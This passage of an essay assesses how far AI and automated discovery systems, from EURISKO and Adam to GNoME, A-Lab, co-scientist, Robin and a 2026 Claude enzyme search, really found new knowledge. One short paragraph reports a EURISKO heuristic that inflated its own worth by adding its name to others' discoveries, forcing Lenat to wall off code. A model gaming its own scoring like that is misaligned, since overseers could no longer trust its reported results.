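Some details make the tournament wins less astonishing. Lenat mentions that a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so another entrant had got most of the way to the same design. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of changes for the following season, Housman (1982) describes a year of tournaments won by "Rocks" instead of sleek wedge-shaped ships, and names the nuclear missile as the best weapon. It sounds as if several players were beginning to find a weakness in the game.

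Lenat had a good idea of the 1982 rules well before the tournament, because Housman's draft was among his computer files by February, about five months earlier. He also told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament. That may well be true, but on its own it makes the second win look like very fast adaptation.

Sceptics have suggested that anyone able to simulate thousands of battles would have won. This is plausible because most tournament battles took people two to four hours, so nobody could have played many by hand. But the game's designers had a computer model too, and they concluded from it that about twenty huge ships would be best. A plain search that made random changes, kept the winners and used no heuristics would settle the matter if it ran the same number of battles, but Lenat reports no such trial for the fleets. He does report that in a simulation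 of animals evolving, random mutation made almost no progress while mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress. So the heuristics probably helped, but we don't know by how much.

For decades nobody could check, because Lenat kept EURISKO's code to himself and later said he had no copy. He was less secretive about AM, and told readers in his thesis which files to take if they wanted to "steal" it. In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, a programmer who goes by White_Flame searched for those file names and found them in a public archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory, along with EURISKO and some files on Traveller. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password while he was alive.

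Another programmer, seveno4, soon had EURISKO running on a revived version of its original Lisp system with almost no changes. seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for loading and starting the program but reports no discoveries. According to *Eurisko lives*, a 2024 post on a Traveller players' forum, the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later. The recovery rules out the suspicion that EURISKO never existed as a working program, but getting it to start does not show whether it would design a winning fleet without Lenat's morning visits.

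### What an observer could have checked in 1983

In *Learning from AM*, Ritchie (1991) found that very little later work had built on AM's apparent breakthrough. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called the program a success for its interesting behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it worked and why it stopped. This is a little unfair to Lenat, who spent years on that question. Haase calls those efforts a novelty in a field that usually abandons its projects after a brief period of attention. But Lenat's explanation came seven years after the thesis, and much of the evidence for it was available sooner.

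The most useful check would have been to plot the share of AM's concepts that Lenat judged good against the length of their definitions. AM stored every definition, and Lenat was already making these judgments. The graph would have shown the share falling as the definitions got longer, and anyone extending the line could have predicted the stall. A total of 200 discoveries hides this decline because a total can only go up.

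A second check was to count how often each important rule had worked. AM's most impressive step, from sets to numbers, depended on a rule that succeeded only once. An observer who knew that would not have expected another step as large.

Testing the judges would also have helped. Somebody could have made random changes to short Lisp programs without using heuristics, mixed the results with AM's, and asked a mathematician who did not know which were which to mark the interesting ones. If the random programs had scored nearly as well, most of the credit would have belonged to Lisp. EURISKO's internal scores were no substitute for an outside judge. One of its new heuristics rose almost to the maximum worth of 999, but Lenat eventually found that it only looked for valuable new conjectures and added its own name to the list of their discoverers. He had to put part of the code where the program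 could not modify it.

Lenat reported in his own paper on EURISKO that in about 500 hours on set theory and number theory, the program considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, but came up with no powerful new heuristics specific to either field. He thought these fields might have been explored too thoroughly already, or his way of organising the mathematics might be too rigid. He also explained that the method kept working because of a steady supply of new kinds of slot, which kept each piece of code short. EURISKO could define some of these itself, and Lenat considered that among the most important things it could do in the long run, but it rarely created slots suited to a new field. Lenat himself had done most of the redesign that had rescued the method since 1976, so a reader in 1983 could reasonably have predicted that progress would slow down whenever he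 stopped. In his next big project, Cyc, people entered general knowledge into a computer by hand.

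## What were the first results from machines that nobody had known before?

Among the discovery programs of the 1970s, only Meta-DENDRAL has a good claim to a new scientific result. The best-known later candidates are a medical hypothesis from 1986, a mathematical proof from 1996 and a set of findings about yeast genes from 2009. All three contained something nobody had known, but the machine did a tiny share of the work in the first case and a large share in the other two.

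### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, was interested in "undiscovered public knowledge", a phrase that *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* traces to him. For example, one group of papers might report that A affects B, and another that B affects C. If nobody reads both groups, nobody will notice that A might affect C, even though both findings are published.

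Swanson's first example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, describes his search. He began with the papers on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched the papers on those properties of blood, leaving out any whose titles mentioned Raynaud's. Some of them reported that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Together, these findings suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, an idea nobody had proposed before.

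Accounts differ on how much of this a computer did. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) credits the find to Arrowsmith, a program by Swanson and Neil Smalheiser, but *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* states that Swanson analysed the titles manually. The manual account is much more likely because, according to *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling*, the strategy Swanson published in 1990 was still a guide to searching online by hand. Arrowsmith came later and automated only one step, listing the terms shared by papers on two topics that the user named. Somebody still had to suspect a connection between the topics and decide which shared terms were meaningful.

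The 1986 hypothesis is therefore a human discovery made with the help of a database, and it should not count as a machine discovery. It did show that the literature contained something for a machine to find.

Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested the idea. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took capsules of fish oil or olive oil. In a letter about the early results, Swanson quoted the doctors' conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". The benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

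The trial was small but encouraging, and there was very little other evidence. About fifteen years later, Wren searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's and found five. Three were about text mining, including Swanson's own, and one was the Albany trial. The fifth found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with a rare disorder of the blood proteins.

Wren also tried to find the link automatically. He built a network of 112,805 medical terms from 12.9 million records and ranked the terms by how many intermediate terms they shared with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th, or 1,512th when he gave more weight to informative connections. The lists included connections that doctors already knew about, so not every term above fish oil was a new hypothesis. Wren also notes that Swanson had not searched in this way. Still, the ranking gives a rough idea of what Swanson contributed.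 Almost any two terms in a network that size have something in common, so a program can easily produce the link between fish oil and Raynaud's along with thousands of others, and the hard part was seeing that this one deserved a trial.

### The Robbins problem

In the second case, a program did the whole search. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", and it underlies both logic and computer circuits. In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that all of it follows from just three equations. Two of them say that order and grouping make no difference when you join things with "or". The third is more complicated, and soon afterwards Herbert Robbins suggested a slightly shorter replacement:

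not( not(x or y) or not(x or not y) ) = x

Let x be "it is raining" and y be "it is Tuesday". The first part inside the outer brackets means that it is neither raining nor Tuesday, and the second means that it is Tuesday and not raining. One or the other is true exactly when it isn't raining, so putting "not" in front of the pair gives "it is raining", which is x.

Ordinary logic therefore obeys Robbins's equation. The hard question is whether every system that obeys Robbins's equation and the two simple ones also obeys the rest of Boolean algebra. Such a system might, for example, break the rule that "not not x" is the same as x. Huntington and Robbins could not settle this, and neither could Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, who passed the problem on to his students. Mathematicians eventually showed that any exception would have to be infinite, so trying out small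 systems could not find one.

William McCune, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, attacked the problem with EQP, a program that derives new equations from old ones by replacing equals with equals. People had prepared the ground in two ways. In the 1980s Steve Winker, also at Argonne, had proved that it would be enough to find two elements, c and d, for which

not(c or d) = not c

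So EQP only had to derive one equation of this form, rather than the whole of Boolean algebra. McCune built the two simple equations into the way EQP matched expressions, so that it didn't waste time on rearrangements. He also limited the length of the equations it kept and chose the rule for deciding which to work on next.

EQP then ran for about eight days without human guidance and found a proof in October 1996. The proof was short enough for mathematicians to check, and they did. Bernd Dahn published a more readable version in 1998, and Louis Kauffman translated the argument into a box notation to make it easier to follow.

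The claim of novelty is very strong because good mathematicians had been looking for this result for sixty years. Its importance is more modest, since the problem was a well-known curiosity and little else in mathematics depended on the answer. On Feng and colleagues' scale for AI mathematics, it would probably be at level 2, a publishable result. Whether it counts as essentially autonomous depends on how much weight one gives to Winker's target. I would call it a collaboration in which the people finished their part before the program started.

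### Adam and the missing yeast genes

Adam was a laboratory robot about the size of an office cubicle, built by Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) described a semi-automated predecessor that worked out what certain yeast genes did, though biologists already knew the answers. It chose experiments by weighing the cost of each one against how well it would distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. This method did about as well as human experimenters, and it cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

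Adam went on to look for answers that were not known. Biochemists knew that certain reactions took place in yeast, and that each needed an enzyme, but not which gene carried the instructions for making it. King's group called these "orphan" enzymes. One that Adam studied helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, which King wrote, and the *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 results describe the cycle:

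1. Adam searched its model of yeast metabolism for reactions with no known gene and picked out those that yeast needs in order to grow normally.
2. It looked for a gene that makes the same enzyme in another species, and found one in the brown rat.
3. It searched the yeast genome for similar sequences and found three. This gave it three hypotheses, one for each gene.
4. It worked out what each hypothesis predicted. If a gene makes the enzyme, yeast without that gene should respond differently from normal yeast when given chemicals involved in nearby reactions. Adam had three suitable chemicals in stock.
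5. It took the yeast strains from its freezer and grew normal and altered yeast, with and without each chemical. There were 24 repeats of each of the four combinations, enough to fill a plate with 96 wells.
6. It measured how cloudy each well became as the yeast multiplied, fitted growth curves, and tested statistically whether the two strains had responded differently.

The results fitted all three hypotheses. Adam could then add the findings to its model and start again.

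It is less clear how much the results of one round shaped the next. The *Supporting Online Material* demonstrates repeated cycles with a rerun of the 2004 problem, on which Adam did slightly better than its predecessor. The logical method that had generated hypotheses in 2004 was too slow for all of yeast metabolism, so for the new findings the group replaced it with the sequence search in steps 2 and 3. The experiments followed a standard design. The evidence that Adam could revise its hypotheses therefore comes mainly from a problem with known answers, and its new findings came more from careful testing of a short list.

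Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes.

| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| New, and supported by Adam's experiments | 12 |
| Already supported by good evidence in the literature | 6 |
| Probably wrong, despite strong experimental support | 1 |
| New, but without significant support | 1 |

Adam rediscovered the six known answers by accident, because its database was incomplete. These rediscoveries are a useful check on the method. Wang and Barabási (2020), in *Meet Adam, the “Scientist” Who Never Sleeps*, mistakenly count them among the twelve, which would leave only six new findings.

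Adam's evidence for the twelve hypotheses was indirect. A difference in growth shows that a gene does something relevant, but not necessarily that it makes the enzyme in question. The hypothesis most likely to be false, that a gene called BCY1 makes the enzyme glutaminase, had some of the strongest support. All eleven chemicals Adam tried had the predicted effect. But BCY1 also helps to control other enzymes, which could explain the same results, and Adam's model did not include this kind of control.

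King's group therefore tested the lysine enzyme directly by purifying the proteins that the three genes make. All three proteins showed the enzyme's activity. The *Supporting Online Material* acknowledges that the enzyme was not strictly an orphan, because a public database already listed one of the three genes as making it. That leaves two new findings with direct confirmation, and the group says only that one of the genes "probably" makes the enzyme. The evidence for the other ten findings comes from growth curves. Two years after publication, King knew of no reported mistakes, but also of no attempt by outsiders to reproduce the work.

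### Were the answers already in the question?

People had done a great deal before Adam started, including building a model that covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists helped build that model, designed the basic format of the experiments, and later worked out why human scientists had missed these genes. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains that the group also manually corrected conflicts between the model and the public database.

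This led to the objection that the new knowledge was implicit in how people had framed the problem. The objection is a version of Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer could only do what we know how to order it to do. Wang and Barabási accept the point and call Adam's novelty "modest at best".

King replied in Scientific American with an argument borrowed from Alan Turing, that people should not get all the credit for a machine's discoveries, just as teachers do not get all the credit for their pupils'. In *Automating Science*, King, Schuler Costa and colleagues add that Adam learned from observing the physical world, so its conclusions did not simply follow from what it had been told. They also concede that the objection "has real teeth", because Adam was very far from seeking out its own problems.

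The reply about observation is the better one. The list of candidate genes was implicit in the databases, and any biologist who ran the same searches would have got much the same list, but the databases did not settle which candidates were right. The experiments could have gone against any of them, and one new hypothesis did fail to get significant support. The objection therefore has little bearing on whether Adam's findings were new. It does weaken them as evidence of autonomy, because Adam could propose only one kind of hypothesis, that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme. On King's own scale, this is at most closed-loop autonomy, within a question that people had set.

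Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*, say that the narrowness of Adam's model helped. Adam's makers left out many facts about yeast, which kept the reasoning manageable and ensured that the robot could test every hypothesis. But the omissions also led to the mistake over BCY1, because the model lacked the relevant facts.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. The claim is reasonable when limited to discoveries made through such cycles, since Meta-DENDRAL and EQP had already produced new knowledge without them.

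### Eve and the malaria drugs

King's next robot, Eve, looked for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how Eve worked in three stages. Eve first tested a large set of compounds one after another, then retested the promising ones. Finally, it learned which chemical structures tended to work and used this to choose what to test next.

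For the tests, people engineered some yeast strains to depend on a parasite's version of an essential enzyme and others to depend on the human version. A good drug would stop the strains with the parasite's enzyme from growing without harming the others.

Eve's main finding was that TNP-470, a compound researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme called DHFR in one of the parasites that cause malaria. In a direct test, the parasite's enzyme was about a thousand times as sensitive to the compound as the human one. Researchers already knew that TNP-470 could stop a related malaria parasite by attacking a different enzyme, so only the second target was new. *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target* (Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues, 2018) later reported that triclosan, an antibacterial once common in toothpaste, also acts on DHFR. Neither finding amounts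 to a malaria treatment.

The TNP-470 result came from Eve's first two stages, in which Eve tested everything in a collection of about 1,600 approved drugs. The learning stage did not produce it, although Eve is often described as a robot that found a drug by learning. Williams and colleagues tested the learning stage separately, on a different collection of 14,400 compounds. They ran three rounds of 96 compounds each, then used results they already had to simulate many more. In one simulation, the best policy was to stop after testing between a third and a half of the collection, which is good evidence that the learning stage could save money.

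### Why the successes did not spread quickly

The table puts the questions about division of labour to the three main cases.

| Question | Fish oil | Robbins problem | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Swanson | Robbins, then McCune | People chose orphan enzymes; Adam found the gaps in its model |
| Who supplied the representation? | Swanson, working with the words in titles | Robbins, Winker and McCune | People, through the model and the permitted form of hypothesis |
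| Who searched? | Swanson, with a database | EQP | Adam |
| Who selected the results? | Swanson | EQP, which stopped at the target | Adam's statistical test |
| Who checked them? | Doctors, in a trial | EQP's rules of inference, then mathematicians | Adam's experiments, then King's group |
| Who said what they meant? | Swanson and the doctors | Mathematicians | King's group |

In the two cases where a machine did the searching, it could find something new without understanding why the result mattered, because people had fixed in advance what it could search through and what would count as success. EQP could produce only equations, and people had specified the form of equation it needed. Adam could only match genes to enzymes, and it had an experiment that could test any match.

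Few fields offered both a problem that a program could search and a quick way to check the results. A machine repeating Swanson's approach could generate any number of hypotheses, but testing one required a clinical trial, which takes months and needs patients. In pure mathematics checking was easy, but most famous conjectures do not reduce to a search for one short equation. McCune and his colleagues later settled further questions with similar programs, but many of these were about finding short sets of axioms, the kind of problem EQP had already solved.

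Even in suitable fields, the preparation was expensive, and much of it could not be reused. Adam's model of yeast metabolism was no use for finding drugs. Eve's robotics were in place by early 2009, but the main paper on its results came out in 2015. Williams and colleagues did make it easier to move from one target to the next. Each new test took about one person-month and $15,000, which they say is much faster and cheaper than usual. But this only helped with diseases in which the target was an enzyme that could function in yeast.

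Sparkes and colleagues said in 2010 that they would not yet call the robots cost-effective compared with human scientists. Adam could run unattended for a few days, but it often broke down, so it was wise to keep a technician nearby.

Another possible explanation is that scientists did not want machines doing their job. King and colleagues quote the philosopher Clark Glymour, who wrote that the automation of discovery had met fierce resistance. Some scientists no doubt felt that way, but drug companies had no general objection to machines in the laboratory, since they had enthusiastically bought robots that could test millions of compounds. The companies automated the step that was the same for every project. Choosing a question, building a model of it and devising a fast test were different each time. Until machines could do some of that work, each new success needed another group of experts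 and several more years.

Preparation time is a better guide for forecasters than the number of discoveries. Adam's twelve findings came from one prepared problem, and a thirteenth of the same kind would have been little evidence that the method would work in chemistry or medicine. Forecasters would have learned more from how long King's group needed to get the robot working on a second, unrelated problem, and how much of that work the robot could do.

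## Why were claims about new materials, treatments and enzymes cut back?

Adam and Eve each took years to prepare for one narrow kind of problem. From 2023, companies and laboratories announced results that were much larger or came from more general systems: millions of predicted crystals, dozens of compounds made by robots, a hypothesis about bacteria, a drug for an eye disease, and an enzyme system found in less than a day. All five claims soon looked less impressive, though only one turned out to be largely wrong. More often, people already knew part of the answer, or the result mattered less than the announcement suggested.

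### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

GNoME is a neural network from Google DeepMind that estimates how stable a proposed crystal would be. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. The researchers generated candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and used the network to select the promising ones. They then checked these with a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics and used the results to train the network further.

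In November 2023, DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystals that were stable compared with those already in databases. About 380,000 remained stable when also compared with one another, and DeepMind offered these as the best candidates for synthesis. For comparison, the main database of known inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries.

Materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri published a review of the shorter list in April 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were trivial variations on known compounds, and many contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling the compounds "materials", a word they thought should be kept for compounds with some demonstrated use. DeepMind stood by its paper.

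Both sides can be right. Cheetham and Seshadri looked at a sample and did not show that the stability calculations were generally mistaken. But stability is a weak requirement, so a list of 380,000 stable compounds is useful to a chemist mainly if there is also a way to pick out the few worth making. GNoME did not provide one.

### What A-Lab's robots made

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, was supposed to help by making predicted compounds quickly. Its first results came out on the same day as GNoME's. Robots mixed and heated powders, then recorded an X-ray diffraction pattern of each product, a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software judged from the pattern whether the target compound had formed and, if it hadn't, changed the recipe and tried again. The group reported that this closed loop made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets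 in 17 days, or 43 with some human help.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the results within days. He then joined a group at Princeton University to check all 43 compounds. In their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude that none was new. The preprint is dated 8 January 2024, less than six weeks after the announcement, and the journal version came out in March.

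Seven of the 43 were only partial successes, because the target made up less than half of the sample. The table shows what the critics found wrong with the other 36.

| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the diffraction pattern very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis is not the one originally predicted | 8 |
| The prediction has atoms in a regular order, but nothing shows that they are, and a known version without that order exists | 24 |
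| The identification is right, but someone had already reported the compound | 3 |

Some compounds had several of these problems, and 35 of the 36 had at least one.

### How disorder makes a known crystal look new

The third problem was the most common, and it began before the robots did anything. If a quarter of the tiles on a floor laid out in a grid are black and the rest are white, the black tiles can form a regular pattern or be scattered at random without changing the grid or the proportions.

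In many crystals, two metals are arranged randomly over the same set of positions. Chemists call this compositional disorder, and they describe such a crystal by saying, for example, that each position is one quarter nickel and three quarters magnesium.

In a disordered compound, different elements share the same set of positions at random. The usual calculations can't easily handle this because they need a definite element in every position, so a computer searching for new crystals arranges the elements in a regular pattern. The regular version usually has a larger repeating unit or less symmetry than the random one, so it counts as a different structure. A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystals, and a target counted as new if the database of known crystals did not contain it. But the Materials Project has no disordered compounds, and the database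 of known crystals lacks many of them. A regular version of an already known disordered compound could therefore pass as a discovery.

The robots probably made the random version when they mixed and heated the ingredients. The two versions can have almost identical diffraction patterns, so the software found a reasonable match with the target and recorded a success.

One of the simplest examples is Mg₃NiO₄, a target containing three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. If the two metals were in regular positions, the diffraction pattern would have extra peaks, which A-Lab's pattern lacks. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also points to a random mixture. It measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In a random mixture, the size should move from one value to the other in proportion to the amount of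 nickel. A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, which is 26 per cent of the way and almost exactly what a mixture with one quarter nickel should give. Chemists had been studying these mixtures as catalysts for years.

For another target, Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, one diffraction peak should be 59 per cent as high as the tallest if magnesium and nickel are ordered, and 33 per cent if they are disordered. The ordered model's peak was far higher than the measured one. The disordered compound had already been reported in 1995.

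X-rays cannot always show whether the atoms in a compound are ordered or disordered. They scatter off electrons, and a tin atom has 50 of these while an antimony atom has 51, so swapping the two barely changes the pattern. Five of A-Lab's compounds contained lead, antimony and a third metal such as tin, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

### What was left of the A-Lab result

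The critics showed that known materials explain A-Lab's data at least as well as ordered compounds do. They have not proved that A-Lab never made an ordered compound, because they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs without the raw measurements, and they say their own fits could be improved. But in a field with so many known compounds, anyone who announces a new one has to rule those out. A-Lab's software checked only whether the pattern could fit the target, not whether a known material would fit better.

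The group showed some awareness of the difficulty in its paper. Where it suspected that disorder had caused a poor fit, it switched to a disordered version of the target. This improved the match, but in most of these cases the disordered version was already known, so the result was no longer new. In response to the early criticism, Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, said that a person could analyze the samples better, and that the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

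Leeman and colleagues were impressed that robots could take over the laborious steps, that software could suggest sensible recipes, and that the whole cycle could run without people. They also found that three of the compounds had appeared in the literature after GNoME's makers copied the database of known crystals. These accidental rediscoveries count slightly in favour of the predictions, because the compounds do exist.

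The claim of autonomy therefore held up much better than the claim of discovery. A-Lab could make dozens of samples in 17 days, but its verifier could not distinguish known compounds from new ones. Running the robots for a year would have produced more samples without reducing the uncertainty about each one. A useful test of whether a later robot laboratory has improved on A-Lab would be how often its software correctly identifies a known compound as known.

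### Co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In biology the systems were more general. Google's co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, is a group of language-model agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them, and rank them in a kind of tournament. The most striking example Google presented with it came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa, who study bacteria at Imperial College London.

The team was interested in certain short stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles. The same stretches turned up in quite different species of bacteria, which was puzzling because most viruses that infect bacteria can enter only a narrow range of them. The team had found the explanation but had not yet published it. The DNA carries instructions for the particle's head, which can attach to tails from many different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter,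 so a head with a different tail can carry the DNA into a different species.

The researchers gave co-scientist the question with some background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed in the laboratory.

This was a much better test than giving BACON the periods of the planets. The answer was unpublished, so the model could not have read it, and the people who posed the question had not built the system around the solution. News reports heavily emphasized the contrast between the system's two days and the team's ten years of work.

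New Scientist pointed out the following month that much of the answer had already been published. In 2023 the same team had published a paper showing that these stretches of DNA make their own heads and take tails from viruses, and that paper was among the material given to the system. The system still had to suggest that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. Penadés agreed that the pieces had been published, but said they had appeared separately, and he credited the system with putting them together.

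The last step seems to have been a real and useful inference, but a much shorter one than the early reports implied. It resembles Swanson's step from fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, with the important difference that a machine took it. The comparison with ten years is misleading because most of those years went into discovering the particles, working out how they were built and doing the experiments. Co-scientist started from the published part of that work and didn't have to prove anything. A fairer comparison would be to give the same page of background to several microbiologists who did not know the answer and count how many ranked the answer first.

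### Robin's drug for an eye disease

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also used experimental results to revise its proposals. In May 2025, FutureHouse announced that Robin had identified ripasudil as a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age.

Robin searched the literature and suggested helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris, which they do less well in the disease. It proposed drugs that might do this, people tested them on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the data. One drug, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, worked well. Robin then suggested a further experiment to find out why, and proposed a second set of drugs. One of these, ripasudil, worked best of all. FutureHouse called this an autonomous discovery because Robin had produced the hypotheses, the experimental plans and the analysis.

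The claim is true in a fairly narrow sense. FutureHouse claimed only that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. Japan had approved the drug for glaucoma in 2014, and biologists routinely used another ROCK inhibitor when growing these cells, so blocking ROCK in them was not a new idea. The loop was closed in the sense that results influenced the system's next proposal, but people chose the disease and did all the laboratory work.

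The bigger limitation is that the evidence comes from cells in a dish. Finding that they clear more debris justifies further tests, but most drugs that look good at that stage never help a patient. Like fish oil before the Albany trial, Robin's proposal has not been tested in patients with the disease. Robin also took much less preparation than Eve, because it worked from the literature and could in principle start on another disease the next day. This is probably the more important advance, and it would be useful to know how many diseases Robin has tried and how often its first choices worked.

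### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that the company's model had "autonomously discovered" an unusual enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's researchers called the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. In CRISPR, the row stores short guides that direct an enzyme to a particular piece of DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that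 only a handful of known systems share ART's features and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA, which explains the excitement.

The technical paper that accompanied the announcement gives a fairly detailed account of the search, which Constantin summarises:

1. People wrote one research brief, asking for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters.
2. Agents planned and carried out the tasks, with a second agent reviewing each one, and opened new tasks as they went.
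3. They found about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes and scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes.
4. They filed 19 reports for people to read.

All this took 21.5 hours without human input. The "950 agents" in news reports were 949 sessions, or separate runs of the model.

ART turned up outside the main line of the search, when one agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme remarked that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report. This is decent evidence that it could adapt to something unexpected, which Coley and colleagues treat as the mark of autonomy. Adam could not have done this because it was limited to one kind of hypothesis.

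People did the rest of the work. They chose to investigate reverse transcriptases, chose the database, read the reports and studied ART in the laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists". Their experiments showed that bacteria copy the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA fifteen minutes after infection, so the repeats probably have a function. The team had not yet shown that the enzyme was active, or that it had anything to do with those RNAs.

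### Was finding the pattern the easy part?

The first objection was about importance. In a widely shared post, the biologist Lucas Harrington wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. It also notes that the enzyme was already known and that only the pattern around it was claimed to be new.

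The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. Anthropic's post cites CRISPR as a discovery that began when somebody noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA. Japanese researchers described those repeats in 1987, but an experiment didn't show that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007, and biologists took another five years to turn the system into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. If ART follows the same course, the agents have done the first and quickest part. ART may also turn out to do nothing very interesting, as many odd patterns do.

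Still, somebody had to notice the repeats in 1987, and reducing 200,000 clusters to 19 reports is part of a biologist's job. Other specialists were cautiously positive. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, who called the work "genuinely intriguing". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin praised such systems for doing "grunt work" under expert direction, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists.

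Finkelstein's point concerns the agents' autonomy more than the importance of what they found. A brief that asks for new reverse transcriptase systems is short, but choosing that family of enzymes requires knowing where surprises are likely. To test how much the choice mattered, researchers could give the same agents the same database and a brief that says only "find something interesting", then have biologists judge the reports without knowing which brief produced each one.

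Anthropic announced one system, ART, from the 19 reports. If most of the other 18 also describe real, previously unknown systems, the method is very powerful. If ART was the only good one, experts did an important part of the work by picking it out.

### Mestre's claim to have been first

The second objection was that the finding was not new. Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. Bot Mutiny reports that the team had been studying these enzymes for four years. Mestre had used Claude heavily during his doctorate, and he kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private account. He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, Anthropic denies this, but Mestre said he would stop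 using Claude anyway.

By October, Mestre had clarified his position, telling CNN that the two pieces of work were "essentially the same finding". According to Recul, he did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

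One question is whether Mestre's team discovered ART before Claude did. His account is specific, and he is unlikely to have invented it, since dated drafts could expose a false claim. But the work was unpublished, so outsiders could not compare it with Anthropic's paper. If he is right, ART was not strictly novel, even though scientists usually, and sensibly, settle priority disputes in favor of whoever publishes first.

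The second question, which matters much more to a forecaster, is whether any information passed from his conversations to the agents. If none did, Claude independently found in under a day what a specialist team had found over several years. That would be just as impressive as finding something nobody knew, and it would be an independent check that the pattern is real. If Mestre's analyses had reached the model, the search would show much less. Neither the timing of the two findings nor their similarity can tell us which happened.

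Anthropic has the records needed to check whether Mestre's conversations were in the training data and what the agent was looking at when it noticed the repeats. Constantin describes the agent coming across the repeats while reading raw DNA, which fits an independent discovery better than a remembered one. But that description comes from the company, and a model that had absorbed a hint might not mention it. The denial is plausible but so far unconfirmed. Google faced a milder version of the same suspicion about Co-scientist when Penadés asked whether the company had access to his computer, and Google told him it did not.

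### Which kinds of revision were most common?

The table sorts the revisions into four kinds. "Main" marks the most serious reduction in each claim, and "disputed" means the evidence had not settled the matter by October 2026.

| Claim | Wrong | Already known | Less autonomous | Less important | Time to the first serious challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
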